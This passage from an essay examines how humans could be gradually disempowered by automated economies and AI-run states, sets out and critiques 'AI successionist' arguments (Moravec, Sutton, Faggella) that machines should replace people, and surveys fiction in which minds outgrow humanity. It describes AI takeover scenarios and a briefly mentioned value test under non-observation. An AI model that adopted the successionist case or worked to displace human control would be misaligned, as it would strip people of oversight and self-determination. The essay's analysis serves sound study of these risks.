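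| 4 | The same machines | Funds whose investors are other automated funds | Automated companies that supply other automated companies |

At the last stage, the economy could still grow and build mines, roads and factories, but no human would work in it, own it or buy anything from it. The novelist Charles Stross had already imagined something similar.

Competition explains the second stage well, because a company can raise its profits by replacing the inventor, the workers or the chief executive. The later stages are harder to explain. A shareholder who does no work doesn't make the company less efficient, so it isn't obvious how competition from rivals would remove that shareholder.

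Alexander's simplest example of trade without people has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 20 tonnes before it wears out. Each robot then yields enough steel to build two, so one robot becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. The loop could grow without any human customer as long as each robot yields more steel than it takes to build. If each yielded only 8 tonnes, the loop would shrink and die out.

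But Alexander saw little reason for anyone to set up such a loop. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones sold to companies that sold to people. The money invested in them also ultimately came from people. He thought a loop would most likely form by accident, perhaps through a long chain of companies that each met the next one's wishes slightly imperfectly. If each of a hundred links preserved 99% of what the previous one passed on, about 37% of what people originally wanted would remain.

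The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell suggested a less accidental route, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. Automated companies can close deals faster with one another than with companies run by people, so they have a reason to prefer automated partners. Over time, they could form a "production web" that has no need to protect human well-being.

Alexander also imagined a rich donor who sets up an automated charity to support mathematics. He reasoned that if it held 0.1% of the world's money, people's wishes would still guide the other 99.9%. That is true at first, but if the charity reinvested everything and grew by 5% a year, while people spent part of their income and their wealth grew by 3%, the charity would own half of everything after about 360 years. This assumes that courts let a machine hold property indefinitely and that nobody changes the rules for centuries.

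Alexander didn't expect this future. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive first, before anyone could build a whole economy around automated companies.

### How economy, culture and state could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues make the most developed case that people could be left behind without an intelligence explosion. They argue that large institutions have served people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions can't function without human work and thought. They think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of human influence as both the deliberate steering and the dependence weaken.

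In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they do useful work. If AI did that work instead, companies would have less reason to supply what people want. People might get little warning from their wages, which in one simplified model rise while people do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse shortly before full automation. Automation could also come sooner if people expect it, because students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected machines to replace.

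Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs needed people to practice them and pass them on. A practice that ruined the communities that adopted it therefore tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting. This is a small example, and it still relied on people finding Sydney interesting enough to write about.

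Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore much of their population.

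*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to look after people. It overstates the case by saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil money has paid for generous public services there, but it hasn't given citizens much power. Norway also found oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions can survive a new source of income if they are already strong when it arrives.

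Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy state tries to repair a failing economy, each measure can ease one problem while making another more likely. Suppose AI companies replace most workers, and the government taxes the companies to give everybody an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the government, which in turn depends on the companies. The companies can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising to keep taxes low. If voters then ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state gains power over what they read.

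People's living standards might hold up or even rise while machines direct a growing share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get basic necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds that keeping people in their jobs may not be enough. A team of people and AI systems could beat an all-human team even if its work reflected the people's values less well, because customers who cared mainly about price and speed would still choose it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process in government, in which officials treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need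 to challenge those decisions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes remedies such as measuring the share of the economy that AI controls, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic processes, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces profits, the more reason companies have to evade it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

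### What competition alone can establish

Competition does much less of the work in the later steps of this argument than in the first.

| Step | What it requires besides competition |
|---|---|
| Companies replace people at some tasks | Machines that do those tasks more cheaply, and laws that allow it |
| Most people can't earn a living | Enough cheap machines to do nearly all valuable work |
| The economy stops serving people | People without much income or property, or machines that control property themselves |
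| Governments stop answering to citizens | Revenue and security forces that don't depend on citizens, and weak elections and courts |
| No country reverses the change | Weak coordination between rival countries |
| The loss becomes permanent | No realistic way for people to regain influence |

The second step doesn't depend on AI progressing quickly. Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could possibly provide. If that is right and machines can in principle do nearly all human work, slow progress only delays the second step. But Bostrom also noted that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it in a particular way, and the remaining steps depend on how people use these machines.

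Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario almost every feedback makes the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening, interpret it and organise against it, so the future could branch, reverse or change abruptly. Serious conflict might even start before machines can replace everyone, because people would react to the expectation of being replaced. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

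Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they give much more detail about why it would fail than about how it might succeed. Jedlička is right that this makes their scenario look smoother than history usually is. But opposition doesn't always succeed. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, and a soldier's refusal matters only while the army needs soldiers. People would therefore have the most leverage early on, when the danger was still easy to dismiss.

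Permanent disempowerment is a separate claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. It adds that meaningful influence doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every part of a system. For example, a government could let AI run its tax office while keeping enough trained staff, records and legal authority to take over again. Competition would give the government a constant reason to cut that spare capacity, because it would go unused in most years.

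## The view that being replaced by our successors could be good

Kulveit and colleagues treat a world that no longer needs people as a catastrophe, but some people who expect a similar world would accept or even welcome it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists" and describes a symposium they held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

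Successionists go further than supporters of "handover", who want people to survive in comfort while AI decides where civilisation goes. Torres points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many technologists who reject successionism still want posthumans to replace the present species. But they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of people, such as uploaded minds.

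### Machines as children

Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). The title refers to intelligent machines, which he considered humanity's children even though they would inherit ideas instead of genes. He predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but denied that this would be oblivion (passage reproduced on organism.earth). His essay *After Life* presents the change as a gain because, once machines matched human minds, culture could develop much faster without depending on biological evolution, and each generation of machines could design a smarter one.

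In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec wrote that people could say humanity had produced "a worthy successor" or that it had transformed itself into something new. The difference mattered little to him because he thought a person was a pattern of activity that could run on other hardware. In *Mind Children*, he imagined a robot surgeon replacing a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one small piece at a time, while the patient stayed awake. If the patient survives, being a person can't depend on living tissue.

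This is a good argument that a machine could be a person. But the operation preserves the memories and character of someone who already existed, and an AI system built from scratch might have no such memories or character.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should be proud of such systems too. He told Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons:

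1. Humanity has no single government or shared view that could direct the whole world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors, so his conclusion is broader than it first sounds. His claim about power is weaker than he suggests. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do property, law and loyal supporters, and the cleverest people rarely run countries. Governments can also agree on one issue without sharing a view of the world, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

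Sutton's pride comes from a very long view of history, in which the universe produced stars, then planets, then life, and now designed beings. He said that people can have children without understanding how a child's intelligence works, whereas designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately. Current AI doesn't fit this description well, because developers mostly can't explain the inner workings of the systems they train. In *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton again called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe.

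Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, would welcome only a worthy successor, which he wants to be conscious and to keep developing new powers. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks guests which posthuman intelligences would "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His January 2026 interview with the writer Robert Wright, in NonZero Newsletter (2026), also covered succession scenarios to avoid. His standard gives people a reason to stop an AI system that falls short of it.

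Robin Hanson argues more modestly that our biological descendants would also come to differ greatly from us. Someone from the year 1000 would find many modern beliefs about religion and marriage wicked. Another thousand years of cultural change and genetic engineering could produce people who seem as strange to us as machines do. Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is a fear of this kind of change. Anyone who would accept such descendants needs a reason other than strangeness to reject machines.

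In an essay in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Lily Davis similarly argues that a strange future has never stopped people from identifying with the next generation. She discusses Elon Musk's description of humanity as a "bootloader", a small program whose only job is to start a larger one. Musk repeated the comparison in an October 2026 post, quoted in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), where he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for a bootloader.

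### The argument in premises

These views have enough in common to support one argument, though each writer relies on some parts of it more than others:

1. What matters is that minds continue, along with whatever makes their lives worthwhile. The human species matters only as a means to this.
2. Machine successors could carry this on better than people can, for example by thinking faster or living in places where people would die.
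3. Resisting them would be futile or wrong.
4. So people should accept being replaced, and perhaps welcome it.

The possibility of good successors is not enough reason for people to accept being replaced. Perhaps some possible machines would be better than people, but AI companies might build quite different ones.

The futility of resisting succession is also a poor reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable too, but that doesn't make it good. Sutton accepts this, since he says succession could turn out well or badly.

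The claim that resisting replacement is wrong depends on machines becoming our moral superiors. According to Vox, successionists conclude that it is wrong even to align AI systems with human values. But nobody could know that a system was morally superior without testing its values. A morally superior being might also see no need to get rid of existing people.

### A rich world that nobody experiences

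Bostrom agrees with successionists that the species isn't what matters most. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he wrote that whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon seems to make no fundamental moral difference. But he feared that competition would produce machines that weren't conscious at all. He compared them to companies and countries, which achieve a great deal but which most people assume feel nothing beyond what their members feel. When a company no longer benefits anyone, people close it without thinking they have harmed the company itself.

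In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a civilisation made up entirely of AI systems that aren't conscious, which would have marvellous technology but nobody to enjoy it.

Scott Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) considers how experience might return. He agrees that competition would strip away love, art and perhaps consciousness, until every agent always did the most productive thing. But the agents would then behave so predictably that an outside observer might mistake the laws of their economy for new laws of physics.

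Simple laws can produce complicated patterns. In Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules, and some patterns copy themselves. If patterns in the economy began to copy themselves, they could mutate and evolve, and eventually some might think and feel. The agents whose trades made up these patterns would go on trading without knowing the patterns existed.

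This is little comfort, and Alexander himself said the second half of the essay should have been a science fiction story. Evolution on Earth took roughly four billion years to get from the first cells to people. The new minds would have no particular connection to humanity, and Alexander thought they might fall into the same competitive trap. Still, the idea is coherent. Brains are conscious even though single neurons presumably aren't, so a conscious whole doesn't need conscious parts. The same reasoning makes it harder to be sure that companies and countries feel nothing.

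Whether AI successors would be conscious is partly a scientific question, but nobody has a reliable test. Current systems learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so they could produce similar descriptions whether or not they felt anything. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed testing a system that had never learned about consciousness from people, to see whether it came up with the idea by itself. If it did, that would be striking evidence of consciousness, though the system might have worked out the idea from other things people wrote.

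A well-supported theory of what makes brains conscious would help more, because engineers could check whether a machine had the same feature. Without such a theory, they can't rule out that a brilliant machine has no inner life, a possibility Peter Watts explores in his novel *Blindsight*. Replacing people with such machines would destroy what Faggella hopes to preserve.

### How much of human value has to carry over

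Even conscious successors might lead nearly worthless lives. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human values in detail. In one of his examples, a mind with every human value except a desire for variety might find the best experience available and repeat it forever. It would be satisfied, but most people would think the future had gone badly wrong.

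The strength of this argument depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1. If the value of a life is the average of these scores, a successor that scores 0 on one part and 1 on the other nine still gets 0.9. If the scores are multiplied instead, that successor gets zero, and one that scores 0.9 on every part gets only about 0.35.

Yudkowsky thought several different losses could each be fatal, but not that every loss would be. That seems plausible. People who can't enjoy music live good lives, but it's hard to call a life good if nothing new ever happens in it.

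Hanson's point about descendants is a serious challenge to Yudkowsky, because if value were this fragile, ordinary cultural change should have destroyed it long ago. One answer is that people in every century have had much the same kind of brain, so they have all felt boredom, pain and attachment to others, even when their beliefs differed enormously. Genetic engineering could remove some of these feelings, so Hanson's comparison is also a reason to worry about biological descendants. Patel similarly told Sutton that although Nazis were human, people would be right to worry if they knew the next generation would be Nazis.

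AI systems that learn from human writing start with far more human material than a mind designed from nothing. This gives some reason for hope, but a system can reproduce human moral judgements without acting on them. Researchers could test whether a system keeps its apparent values when it seems to be unobserved, and whether its successors keep them too. Sutton also warned that if a digital mind sent out copies to learn things and then absorbed what they had learned, that information might contain viruses or hidden goals that changed or destroyed the original.

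Other critics think human ties matter even if successors would be happier and wiser. Parents wouldn't exchange their child for a cleverer, more cheerful one, and they don't have to prove that theirs is the best. People might owe humanity a similar loyalty. Sutton said we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring or as something alien. But family ties usually depend on things like years of care, not just on a decision, and most people have had no part in raising an AI system.

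Stewart (2025), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, also rejects the idea of a "digital species" with a rightful claim to lead, and argues that people have an advantage that comparisons of brainpower leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value. They would consider a successor only if something like an incurable virus pushed humanity to the brink of extinction. But they base this value on people being sentient, conscious and rational, and a machine might be all three. Their argument is a good reason to keep people alive, but it doesn't show that a machine successor would be worth less.

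No experiment can settle how much loyalty people owe their own species, but experience could change the answer. If people lived alongside AI systems for several generations and formed lasting ties with them, the case for calling those systems family would be stronger.

### Whether people would choose it

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that it is hard to see how most of humanity would consent to even the happier plans for handover. She quotes a recent essay by Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that it was.

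Consent would matter even if the successors were certain to be wonderful. Suppose somebody could replace everyone in a town with happier people. The newcomers' happiness wouldn't give anyone the right to remove the residents without their consent.

Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, though he points out that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. But that could equally be a reason to give them more influence. His wish for voluntary change also fits badly with his belief that succession is inevitable, because a choice means little if refusing makes no difference.

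A gradual succession could avoid outright force. People might have fewer children each generation and leave more of their property to machines. But if they did so because they could no longer earn enough to raise a family, it would be odd to call that a free choice.

AI companies began arguing publicly about consent in late 2026. Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected surrendering human free will to AI. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026).

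In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts Amodei's denial. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but says the public strongly opposes it. If so, people would be unlikely to vote for handover now, let alone extinction.

Many people in the industry seem resigned to losing control, whether or not they approve. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that machines will replace people as the driving force of society a "silent consensus". As The Harvard Crimson reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, and urged his audience to reject it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handing control to AI isn't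 a good solution, but the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes the compromise of continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people.

Successionists have their own reason to favour delay. Suppose a good successor civilisation would last a billion years. Waiting a century to find out whether the machines were conscious, and to let people decide, would use up one ten-millionth of that time, while replacing people with machines that felt nothing would lose everything good about that future. Waiting would be a mistake only if it hardly improved the odds of a good outcome, or if it made some other disaster more likely, such as a war that destroyed people and machines alike. Sutton may be right that a divided world would find it hard to wait, but the difficulty alone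 wouldn't make waiting the wrong choice.

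## Science fiction in which minds outgrow humanity

Novelists described humanity's successors decades before Moravec called intelligent machines our children. A novelist has to settle details that an essay can leave out, such as how the remaining people spend their days and whether anyone tells them what has happened.

Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) is a history of eighteen human species over about two billion years. The third species, skilled at shaping living things, creates giant brains that fill whole buildings. The brains gradually take control of their makers and later kill almost all of them. They can answer most questions of fact, but without bodies or ordinary emotions they can't judge what is worth doing, so they eventually design a new human species that can. Stapledon described artificial minds designing their successors 35 years before Good's paper, and he anticipated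 Chalmers's doubt that wisdom would grow as easily as calculating ability.

In Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), aliens called the Overlords take charge of Earth and end war and poverty. After a few comfortable generations, the world's children develop strange mental powers and begin to merge into a collective intelligence, the Overmind. Their parents can no longer reach them, nobody has any more children, and the species dies out. The Overlords are far more intelligent than people, but they can't join the Overmind either. Hanson argued that biological descendants could become as strange to us as machines. The parents in Clarke's novel see this happen to their own children and take no comfort in being related to them.

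### Lem's machine that stops talking

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and completed it in 1981. The American military builds a supercomputer, Golem, to plan its strategy, but Golem finds the nature of existence more interesting than war. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists.

Golem tells its listeners that evolution preserves the genetic code and that living bodies only serve to copy it. It calls human intelligence an accident of this process and says people will eventually have to choose between keeping their present nature and becoming more intelligent. In a later lecture, Golem explains that minds come in levels separated by "zones of silence". A mind climbing to the next level can't communicate on the way and may not survive.

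Then Golem falls silent. The scientists can't tell whether it has reached a higher level, broken down or destroyed itself. Another machine, Honest Annie, never bothered to talk to people.

Golem doesn't harm people, but they lose a teacher they can't replace. Lem's levels also raise a problem for Chalmers's chain of steadily improving machines. If no design between two levels works, a series of small improvements stops at the first gap, and only a risky leap could continue it.

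### Vinge and the story nobody could write

Vinge ran into the problem of writing about superhuman minds long before his 1993 essay. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked directly to a computer's store of information. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human with such a link. Vinge tried something similar, but John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it. Vinge later recalled that Campbell's letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

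Campbell had a point, because a novelist can't give a character an idea that no human could have. The novelist can make a clever character seem faster, by having it reach in seconds an answer that took the novelist a month. Vinge's later novels get around this limit in two ways.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) never shows the superhuman minds. Its characters own devices that create "bobbles", spheres inside which time stops, so people can skip thousands of years in an instant. Travellers who come out after the twenty-third century find the Earth empty. About fifty million years later, a few hundred survivors are trying to restart the human race, and they never find out for certain what happened. Some think aliens or a war killed everyone else. Others think people joined their minds to machines and to each other and became something that no longer needed the Earth.

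The survivors are also unequal, because technology was advancing so fast before the disappearance that people who left a few years later have far better weapons, medicine and automation. If technology had doubled in power every year, someone who left ten years after a neighbour would own equipment about a thousand times as powerful. The later travellers dominate the earlier ones, though both groups are human. An explosion could therefore leave many people behind before any superhuman mind existed.

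Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is set in a galaxy divided into zones, where different physical laws limit how well minds and machines can work. Near the centre, even human intelligence is impossible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nobody can build a superhuman machine or travel faster than light. Both become possible farther out, and the outermost region is home to godlike "Powers", which usually lose interest in lesser civilisations within years. Characters with human-level minds can exist in a universe full of superintelligence because they can stay where the Powers can't follow.

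The plot begins when human researchers open an ancient archive near the outer region and wake a hostile Power, which takes over one civilisation after another. The heroes stop it by extending the Slow Zone outward. This also strands countless civilisations, many of which depend on machines that no longer work.

Real physics sets no such limit just above the human level. A government that wanted a slow zone would have to create one, for instance by restricting computing power, and Vinge's ending suggests the harm that might do. The restriction would stop useful machines as well as dangerous ones, and it would do more harm the longer people had relied on the useful ones.

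### *Accelerando* and an economy that people can't join

*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows three generations of one family through the twenty-first century, with the intelligence explosion in the middle of the story. Manfred Macx gives away inventions in a Europe not very different from today's. His daughter Amber travels to another star as an emulation, and her son Sirhan lives in a city floating in the atmosphere of Saturn. A review on the website Fourmilab notes that even greatly enhanced people perceive the main events only dimly. Stross gets around Campbell's objection by having the family try to work out what the machines are doing and often fail.

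By the 2070s, vast machine intellects have found a better way to allocate resources than the market, called Economics 2.0. In a market, many companies start and most fail before it becomes clear which are useful, whereas members of the new system trade optimally from the beginning. Their money measures originality, meaning whatever lets one mind outmanoeuvre another.

Stross explains how people lose their place in the economy, though he never says how the calculations work, and hardly could. Emulated workers copy themselves until they fill all the available computers, and the value of their labour keeps falling, much as Hanson predicted. They could in principle live on their investments, but an unaltered mind can't understand how to invest under the new system. Nor does it help to retrain, which Sirhan says is about as hard as retraining as a seagull.

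People can get mental extensions that let them take part, but these replace their stream of consciousness with a log of bids and requests passing between programs. Although the result is very efficient, Sirhan doesn't consider it a conscious human being. This is close to Bostrom's story of the Mindless Outsourcers, except that Stross's people know what the change will do to them and must choose between their minds and their livelihoods.

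Economics 2.0 spreads because each new member makes it more useful to the others. Suppose an economy has 100 companies, and two of them can trade under the new system only if both have joined.

| Companies that have joined | Pairs that can trade under the new system | Pairs left entirely outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 4,005 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 90 | 4,005 | 45 |

Early on, a company loses little by staying out. Once 90 have joined, the remaining ten have only one another as partners if the members stop using the old system. Those ten then become poorer, even though they perform as well as before.

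This happens to a version of Amber who stayed at home and rules a small moon of Jupiter. Her husband, a Muslim scholar, spends too long trying to reconcile the new system with Islamic rules on finance. The couple's scruples may be reasonable, but their competitors don't have to wait for them, and by the time they are ready, their kingdom is poor. It later goes bankrupt.

Companies in Stross's *Accelerando* have also become independent agents. Alexander's "Ascended Economy?" describes automated companies that trade without human owners or customers, but Stross's companies also hunt down debtors to seize their memories. Amber finds the remains of an alien civilisation where such companies use conscious minds as money. She concludes that complex systems for allocating resources eventually turn on their makers, and that "if you don't jump to get out of their way, they'll reallocate you."

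Marszalski, in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, observes that people have always understood an economy as a way to meet human needs, whichever economic theory they favoured. Economics 2.0 still allocates resources, but nobody has to need anything in the human sense. Its superhuman traders can evidently still be defrauded. Amber's ship brings home an alien that is roughly a living pyramid scheme, and when it gets into the system, the family expects a bubble and a crash within hours.

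The people on Saturn live quite pleasantly for a while, and they aren't poor by any earlier standard. According to a leaflet for new arrivals, food, housing, clothing and monster trucks are free. The leaflet describes their new society as richer than any they have heard of, but a "poverty-stricken backwater" beside its neighbours, whose economy they can't enter without "dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The city forbids anyone to set up a limited liability company. Kulveit and colleagues call this condition relative disempowerment.

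### The Vile Offspring

It can't last, because the machines want the same matter and sunlight. Manfred's former wife Pamela calls them the "Vile Offspring", a bitter reply to people who had called them "mind children". They take apart Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon, with the Earth to follow, and turn the material into computers arranged in shells around the Sun. The half-built shells darken the Earth's sky until plants begin to starve for light.

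Pamela remembers starvation and forced conversions under earlier machines. The latest machines are less hostile but much more alien. Stross compares people to tapeworms, which have about a thousand neurons to a human's hundred billion. The Offspring are at least as far above people as people are above tapeworms. The people on Saturn can no more learn why the Offspring keep sending them reconstructed copies of historical figures than a tapeworm can learn why its host is breathing faster. The reason might be research, revenge or a process that no conscious part of the Offspring has noticed.

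Amber stands for election on a promise to evacuate everyone. In a campaign of about three minutes, some six million copies of her set out to talk to voters. She loses, because most of the voters are reconstructed people or older arrivals from Earth who don't believe they are in danger. Their votes still count, but they use them to reject the plan that might save them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens will lose influence over the state. Stross raises the possibility that citizens will keep their influence but not understand enough to use it well.

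Sirhan has another plan, in which people would send copies of themselves to spend years in fast simulated worlds learning different skills, then keep whichever version is most in demand. This would keep some people employed for longer, but it would also subject the possible versions of a single person to the selection that Bostrom feared.

People survive by leaving the solar system. The Offspring have a strong reason to stay near the Sun, where energy is plentiful and signals don't take years to arrive. By the last chapter, biological creatures can no longer live in the solar system, but some live in a diamond cylinder between the stars. Manfred warns that escape may only postpone the problem, since people who remain inventive will eventually build such machines again.

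The mechanism convincingly explains why people lose their jobs. It also excludes them from investment, but they lose the planets because nobody can defend their property. Mercury weighs about 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, or roughly 30 billion tonnes for each of the eleven billion people and near-people in the novel. If they had owned it and could have enforced their claim, the Offspring would have had to buy it from them, and everyone could have been immensely rich without understanding Economics 2.0. But in the novel, the old states have vanished and anyone can buy a ready-made legal system.

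### Scientists who can only interpret

Ted Chiang's one-page story in *Nature*, "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000), describes a much gentler future. It takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Gene therapy before the brain begins to form has produced "metahumans", who do all the important science and share it directly from brain to brain. Human journals at first printed translations of this work, but even the most brilliant humans found them puzzling.

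Some human scientists gave up. The rest now study the metahumans' work in three ways. They interpret the translated papers, and experiments have confirmed one reading of ten-year-old publications on genetics. They take apart metahuman devices to learn the physical principles behind them. They also observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, such as a huge particle collider under the Gobi Desert. The portable detector they use is itself a metahuman device that they don't fully understand.

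The editorial considers the objection that this research is a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get European steel tools. It replies that people aren't competing with metahumans, because there is plenty for everyone. Human scientists are still adding to what humans know, and they might notice something useful that metahumans would never think of, such as a treatment that lets an adult gradually become a metahuman.

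This last hope is uncertain, since the treatment might lie far beyond what people can discover. But the editorial answers this well by noting that humans no smarter than its readers invented the technology that made metahumans possible. That invention also caused humanity's trouble, because people could not keep up with the superior minds they had created, as Good predicted would happen with machines.

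The hardest part of Chiang's story is the choice parents face. If they let a metahuman child connect with other metahumans, they can no longer understand the child. If they refuse, they deprive the child of nearly all the company it could have. Almost no parents choose the therapy any more, so the culture has split in two without war or hunger. Chiang renamed the story "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*.

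Theoretical computer scientists have a related worry in 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Those authors could still come to understand their results with enough effort, whereas Chiang's scientists have recovered only fragments of theirs after decades of study.

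### *Blindsight* and the cost of being conscious

Chiang's metahumans presumably enjoy their discoveries, but in *Blindsight* (2006) Watts imagined minds that surpass people and experience nothing. The title refers to a real condition in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas say they can't see an object but can still point to it or avoid it. Evidently some visual processing can guide movement without awareness. Watts extended this idea to a whole species and included more than twenty pages of notes and references.

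In the novel, a crew of heavily altered people travels to the edge of the solar system to meet an alien vessel. The vessel speaks fluent English, learned from human broadcasts. The crew's linguist gradually realises that it is only matching patterns and doesn't understand what it says. The creatures on board solve difficult problems faster than people, but they have no sense of self. Human speech, with its endless talk about feelings, looks to them like a signal designed to waste a listener's time, so they treat it as an attack.

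The narrator, Siri Keeton, does a job much like that of Chiang's scientists. He reports on experts so altered that ordinary people can't follow them, and he describes their behaviour without fully understanding their work. Back on Earth, many people with no useful role have retired into a virtual world called Heaven. By the end, Siri suspects that conscious beings may be losing control of the Earth as well.

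MetaFilter's *If we're not in pain, we're not alive* (2014) quotes the novel's challenge to readers about consciousness: "Do you even know what it's for?" The novel's answer is that consciousness may be an accident and a disadvantage, because a mind that reflects on itself uses energy and time that a competitor could use to act. Bear (2011), in *Best SFF Novels of the Decade*, could think of only one other novel that treated consciousness as self-destructive, Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos*, in which the last people evolve over a million years into furry swimmers with small brains.

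Watts's aliens are intelligent without being conscious, which is the fear behind Bostrom's "Disneyland without children", except that they never had consciousness to lose. If Watts is right, engineers could build unconscious minds from the start, without anyone deciding to give up consciousness.

Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* (2026) finds the novel's premise much easier to accept now than in 2006, because billions of people talk to chatbots that the reviewer hopes have no self-awareness. Chatbots show that fluent language is possible without a human upbringing or a body, but not that it is possible without consciousness. The brain condition blindsight doesn't show that consciousness is useless either, because people with it usually do worse than people with normal sight and seldom act on what they can't consciously see unless somebody prompts them.

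### Four forms of exclusion

Good's phrase about human intelligence being "left far behind" could describe any of these worlds, but life would differ greatly from one to another. People can be left behind because they cannot understand the greater minds, because they are excluded economically, or because those minds leave or are indifferent to them.

| Form of exclusion | What happens | Clearest example | What people might keep |
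|---|---|---|---|
| Incomprehension | People can't follow the most important work or decisions | "Catching crumbs from the table" | Income, safety and the benefits of discoveries |
| Economics | People can't earn or invest in the main economy | Economics 2.0 in *Accelerando* | Trade among themselves and whatever they own |
| Departure | Greater minds leave or stop communicating | *Golem XIV* and *Marooned in Realtime* | The Earth, and control of their own affairs |
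| Indifference | Greater minds use what people need without taking them into account | The Vile Offspring in *Accelerando* | Only what nobody else wants |

A remedy for one form of being left behind may not help with another. A guaranteed income would have saved Amber's kingdom from bankruptcy, but it wouldn't help Chiang's scientists understand a metahuman paper. A perfect explanation of Economics 2.0 wouldn't restore light to the Earth's fields.

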